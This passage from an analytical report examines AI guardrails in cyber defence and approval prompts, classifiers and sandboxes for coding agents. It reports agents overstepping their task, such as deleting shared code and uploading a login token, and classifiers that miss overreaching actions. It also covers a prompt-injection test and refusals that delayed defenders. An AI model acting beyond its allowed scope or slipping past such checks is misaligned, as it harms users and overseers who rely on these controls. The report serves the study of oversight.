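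Critics reply that attackers can choose a model without guardrails. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that restricting defenders while attackers still have capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". If an open-weight model is as good as a hosted one, the hosted model's refusals prevent little harm, but they also hinder defenders little once they have switched. The better the hosted model is by comparison, the more its refusals hinder both attackers and defenders.

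It is unclear whether refusals increase or reduce total harm. Victims reported the delays that refusals caused, but an attacker who gives up after a refusal leaves no breach to count. Neither Hugging Face's experience nor the competition supports the claim that guardrails help attackers more than defenders.

### Vetting the person instead of the request

Under vetted access, the developer checks who someone is, which the text alone does not show, and then relaxes the guardrails for that person or organisation. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, contrasts two versions. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small, tightly controlled consortium called Project Glasswing, while OpenAI opened its programme to vetted government bodies at every level, including local offices. A small group is easier to supervise but leaves out more defenders. Access restrictions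 can also fail, since Homeland Security Newswire reports that unauthorised parties had obtained access to restricted models.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had two tiers since August 2026. Blue is for most defenders and covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. It removes GPT-5.6 Sol's separate filters but keeps the model's trained refusals. Red offers models trained to refuse less, for authorised work that includes testing whether an attack would succeed. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* cites OpenAI's figure of 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

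According to OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, an individual needs a paid plan, extra account security with a physical security key, and a verified identity to qualify. Organisations apply through a separate process. Everyone must be working on systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI excludes people under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region. Its support staff cannot reverse a failed verification.

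These checks make false claims harder, but they don't show what an approved person intends to do, so OpenAI also monitors use. Approved accounts are attractive to thieves. The OpenCode breach exposed customers' keys to AI services, and a key stolen from an approved project might give a thief that project's relaxed guardrails. For GPT-6 Cyber, a more restricted model in the Red tier, OpenAI also requires the customer's internet address to be on an approved list, which would make a stolen key harder to use.

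### Access in an emergency

OpenAI does not promise a decision within any set time. According to its help page, verification may be quick, but access also depends on a wider review and account setup. OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face by 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. OpenCode had access by 20 October, when Axios reported on it, so it waited at most four days. A small hospital might wait longer than these two well-known technology companies, whose breaches were in the news.

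Even four days is too long for a team that needs to know that night which credentials to cancel. Vetted access is therefore more useful if arranged before an attack than as a way to get past a refusal during one. An organisation that applies early can still lose access. OpenAI removed some individual users' access because of a fault in its verification process and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. A user who loses every way of signing in must wait 48 hours to recover the account, even with a valid recovery key.

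An approved analyst can also be working under the standard safeguards without realising it. For at least one model, leaving a setting out of the request brings them back, and OpenAI warns that an ordinary answer does not prove that Daybreak is on. Airline pilots have had similar trouble knowing which mode their automation was in. Approval for Blue doesn't cover every model. Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026, kept its standard safeguards under Blue, so a defender might have to choose between a stronger model and one that refuses less.

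### Defenders left out

Small organisations may have nobody who can apply for access or use it well. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support to reach some of these organisations. According to TechRadar, the subsidised access will start in the United States, and water systems and electric grid operators will be among the first to receive it.

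Organisations can also hire an approved security company. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) lists 16 companies in OpenAI's partner programme, including IBM and CrowdStrike. The partner uses the model and gives the customer the results, which suits an organisation with no security team. But the customer has to find a partner and agree on the limits of the work, preferably before an attack.

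Rob T. Lee, a former research chief at the training institute SANS who co-wrote a post-mortem on the Hugging Face attack, recommends testing an open-weight model in advance instead of relying on an exception process. This avoids the filters and the wait for approval, and it works in regions that Daybreak does not cover. But it requires suitable hardware and someone who can run the model, and Hugging Face can meet those requirements more easily than a town council can. Open-weight models can refuse too, as Llama did in the competition, so the test should include logs from a past attack.

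## Approval prompts for AI coding agents

AI agents take actions as well as answer questions, so their developers have to decide which actions need a person's approval first. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have provided the most evidence on how well requiring approval works.

A programmer gives the agent a task, such as fixing a fault in a payment page. The agent reads the project's files, edits the code, runs tests and tries again if they fail. Along the way it runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. These can install a program, but they can also delete a folder or send a private file to another computer. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that these effects may leave no trace in the finished code, so a programmer who reviews only the code can miss them.

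Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes two examples from inside the company of an agent going further than the user intended while working on the user's task. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every file change and shell command. The prompt is a soft stop on the agent that only the user can release. Unlike most of the earlier cases, in which a machine or a rule checked the operator, this one relies on the operator to check the machine, so the barrier works only if the user is paying attention when they click.

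### What an approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thought such a high rate suggested many users were clicking by reflex.

The rate is weak evidence for that, because most commands are safe. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who stops every dangerous command and approves the rest has an approval rate of 99.9%, compared with 100% for a user who approves everything. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, since users may have become careless or the agent may have started proposing better commands.

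In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, about 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

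Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 programmers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was similar among programmers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) and those who did not (67%). It was higher among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much the programmers used agents. Knowing about the danger evidently isn't enough to make people read the prompts. Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own habits, and people may not notice how little they read.

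### The planted-command test

To test whether people read approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but nobody told them which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that they should have rejected. Approving it did nothing harmful, because only the text had changed.

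Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a second AI model that checks actions before they run) takes over the approvals. Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one side caught, and the other figures in this table can be calculated from those.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
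| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

This is much better evidence than an approval rate because every planted command was dangerous, so every approval was a mistake. In the table, testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so a tester would probably have been a poor backup for it.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had seen 50 or more prompts may have clicked fastest all along.

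The testers, who were paid to use an unfamiliar environment, also had little to lose. Programmers with their own work on the disk would probably read the prompts more carefully, so 13.6% may be too low for ordinary users. Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted to make auto mode the default, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

Approval prompts are less valuable when users pay less attention to them, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds. Users who catch every dangerous command spend about 1.4 hours on prompts for each one they stop. Users who catch 13.6% spend about 10 hours, and those who catch 5% spend about 28. Losing a customer database would be far worse than losing 28 hours of work, so even badly read prompts can be worth having if there is no better protection. They aren't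 worth the time if the worst likely outcome is a lost draft.

### What the classifier gets wrong

As with refusals, the classifier's score on the planted commands means little without its rate of false blocks. Anthropic did not give that rate in August, but its earlier account gave one for a two-stage version. In that version, a quick first check is biased toward blocking, and a slower second check re-examines whatever the first one flagged.

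| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removed nearly all the false blocks but let more overreaching actions through. The false-block rate is based on 10,000 actions by Anthropic's own staff, while the miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

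An outside test gave far worse results than Anthropic's. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, and the classifier wrongly blocked 32% of the harmless actions it checked. The researchers don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figures, because their tasks were so different from ordinary use.

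Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes.

Gusto, a payroll company and Anthropic customer, found that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic took this as a sign that the classifier was useful, but false blocks alone could produce that figure. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with only 26 actions would include a block even if no agent attempted anything dangerous.

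Anthropic also had an outside firm test auto mode against prompt injection, in which text the agent reads contains hidden instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. The independent programmer Simon Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026).

### When people do read the prompt

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an imaginary assistant for a day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. A second reviewed only the actions that an AI model had not cleared. The third set rules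 in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. Each rule allowed that kind of action, forbade it or required approval.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when prompted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| An AI model first, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

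People who reviewed every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones but only 40% of the unnecessary ones, so they were telling the two apart. They were also more lenient when little was at stake, with 88% allowing an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% allowing a public post saying the user was travelling.

Any of three advantages could explain why Yan's participants did better than Anthropic's testers: their prompts described actions in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third warranted closer review. The study was also a simulation, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass.

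Browser warnings are an older example of prompts that many people heed. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users. People continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and a quarter of Chrome's. According to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*, they continued past 33% of Firefox's warnings that a site's secure connection could not be trusted, and 70% of Chrome's.

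The gap between the browsers suggests that warning design matters, although the browsers also had different users. Akhawe and Felt concluded that warnings can work, but they advised designers to limit how many warnings people see (CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*). Claude Code originally showed users many approval prompts, much as hospital systems show clinicians many alerts, most of which they override.

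### Asking less often

Agents could instead ask only before consequential actions. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often an agent asks for input, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones. In the larger survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to stop before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% when instructions were ambiguous.

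The errors then depend on who decides which actions are consequential. If the designer decides, an action that is routine in most projects but destructive in one will run without a prompt, and the user won't get the chance to apply local knowledge, such as which "test" database holds customer records.

If users decide which commands need approval, they may exempt too many. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules to let some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether. These workarounds leave some users of a strict product with less protection than a milder default would give them.

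Yan's third group had the opposite difficulty because they left most decisions for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They still felt as much in control as the other groups. It is unclear why they were so lenient, since these prompts covered only actions they had chosen to be asked about.

### Approving the plan

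The agent can also ask the user to approve a plan for the whole job before it starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more dangerous actions. A plan gives the user more to disagree with, and many rejections may just mean the user wanted a different approach.

That is still useful, because wrong approaches are common. When Wu and colleagues asked programmers why they interrupted agents, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan shows a misunderstanding or wrong direction before the agent starts work. Reading commands one at a time is a poor way to find these problems, because each command can look sensible on its own.

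Plan review shifts the remaining errors to execution. A user might approve a plan that includes "remove old files", and the agent might then choose the wrong folder. The user may also treat approval of the plan as approval of everything that follows, the same mistake the classifier made when it treated a user's consent as broader than it was. A second check when the agent departs from its plan would help with new steps, but it wouldn't catch a planned step carried out badly.

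Checking only at the end is riskier because the commands have already run, and reviewers can also get used to approving finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Comments per review were 22% lower in the most experienced tenth of reviews than in the least experienced tenth. Approval of code written by people fell in the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, which would mean some of the extra approvals were correct.

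### Confining the agent

A sandbox is a workspace that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. It enforces those limits even if the user has stopped reading the approval prompts. A command that deletes everything inside a sandbox may set the user back an afternoon but leave the company's systems untouched.

Sandboxes take work to maintain, though. Anthropic notes that someone has to configure each new capability, and that tasks needing the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. Overly tight settings block legitimate work, and users may respond by loosening them more than necessary. Sandboxing therefore shifts errors to the configuration and to whatever crosses the boundary. For example, faulty code written inside a sandbox can still do harm once someone releases it.

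Three interviewees in the study by Salerno and colleagues paid less attention to approval prompts when the agent was in a controlled environment. This is reasonable as long as the environment's boundary holds and the user knows where it is, but it becomes dangerous if a programmer brings the habit back to a computer with no sandbox.

### Letting a machine approve

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic made auto mode, which automates approval, the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. By November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

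A false block usually leads only to a retry, so it does much less damage than a false refusal during a cyberattack. A miss is more serious because the command runs without anyone reviewing it, and the user may not find it afterwards either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of programmers kept or audited a log of what their agents did, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

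Users seem to shift some of their attention from approving the agent's actions to watching it work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Watching is a better use of attention than clicking through routine commands, but it requires someone to be there, and some companies now leave agents running overnight.

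The return to manual approval is the weakest part of this arrangement because of the automation conundrum. A user who hasn't followed the agent's work now has to judge the actions that the classifier found most suspicious. However, a prompt that appears once a week is more noticeable than one that appears every ten seconds. Yan's second group provides a little evidence on which effect is stronger. Seven of their ten prompts were about overreaching actions, yet they approved 46% of those, a slightly higher share than people who saw every prompt did. The difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that removing routine prompts made people more careful.

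That group supervised the assistant for only a few minutes. Researchers could adapt Anthropic's test to learn what happens after an agent has worked unattended for hours. They would let the agent run alone, then bring the programmer back and include, among the next few prompts, a command that looks dangerous but does nothing if approved. They could also give some programmers, but not others, a short summary of the agent's work just before the prompts, to see whether it helps them catch the command.
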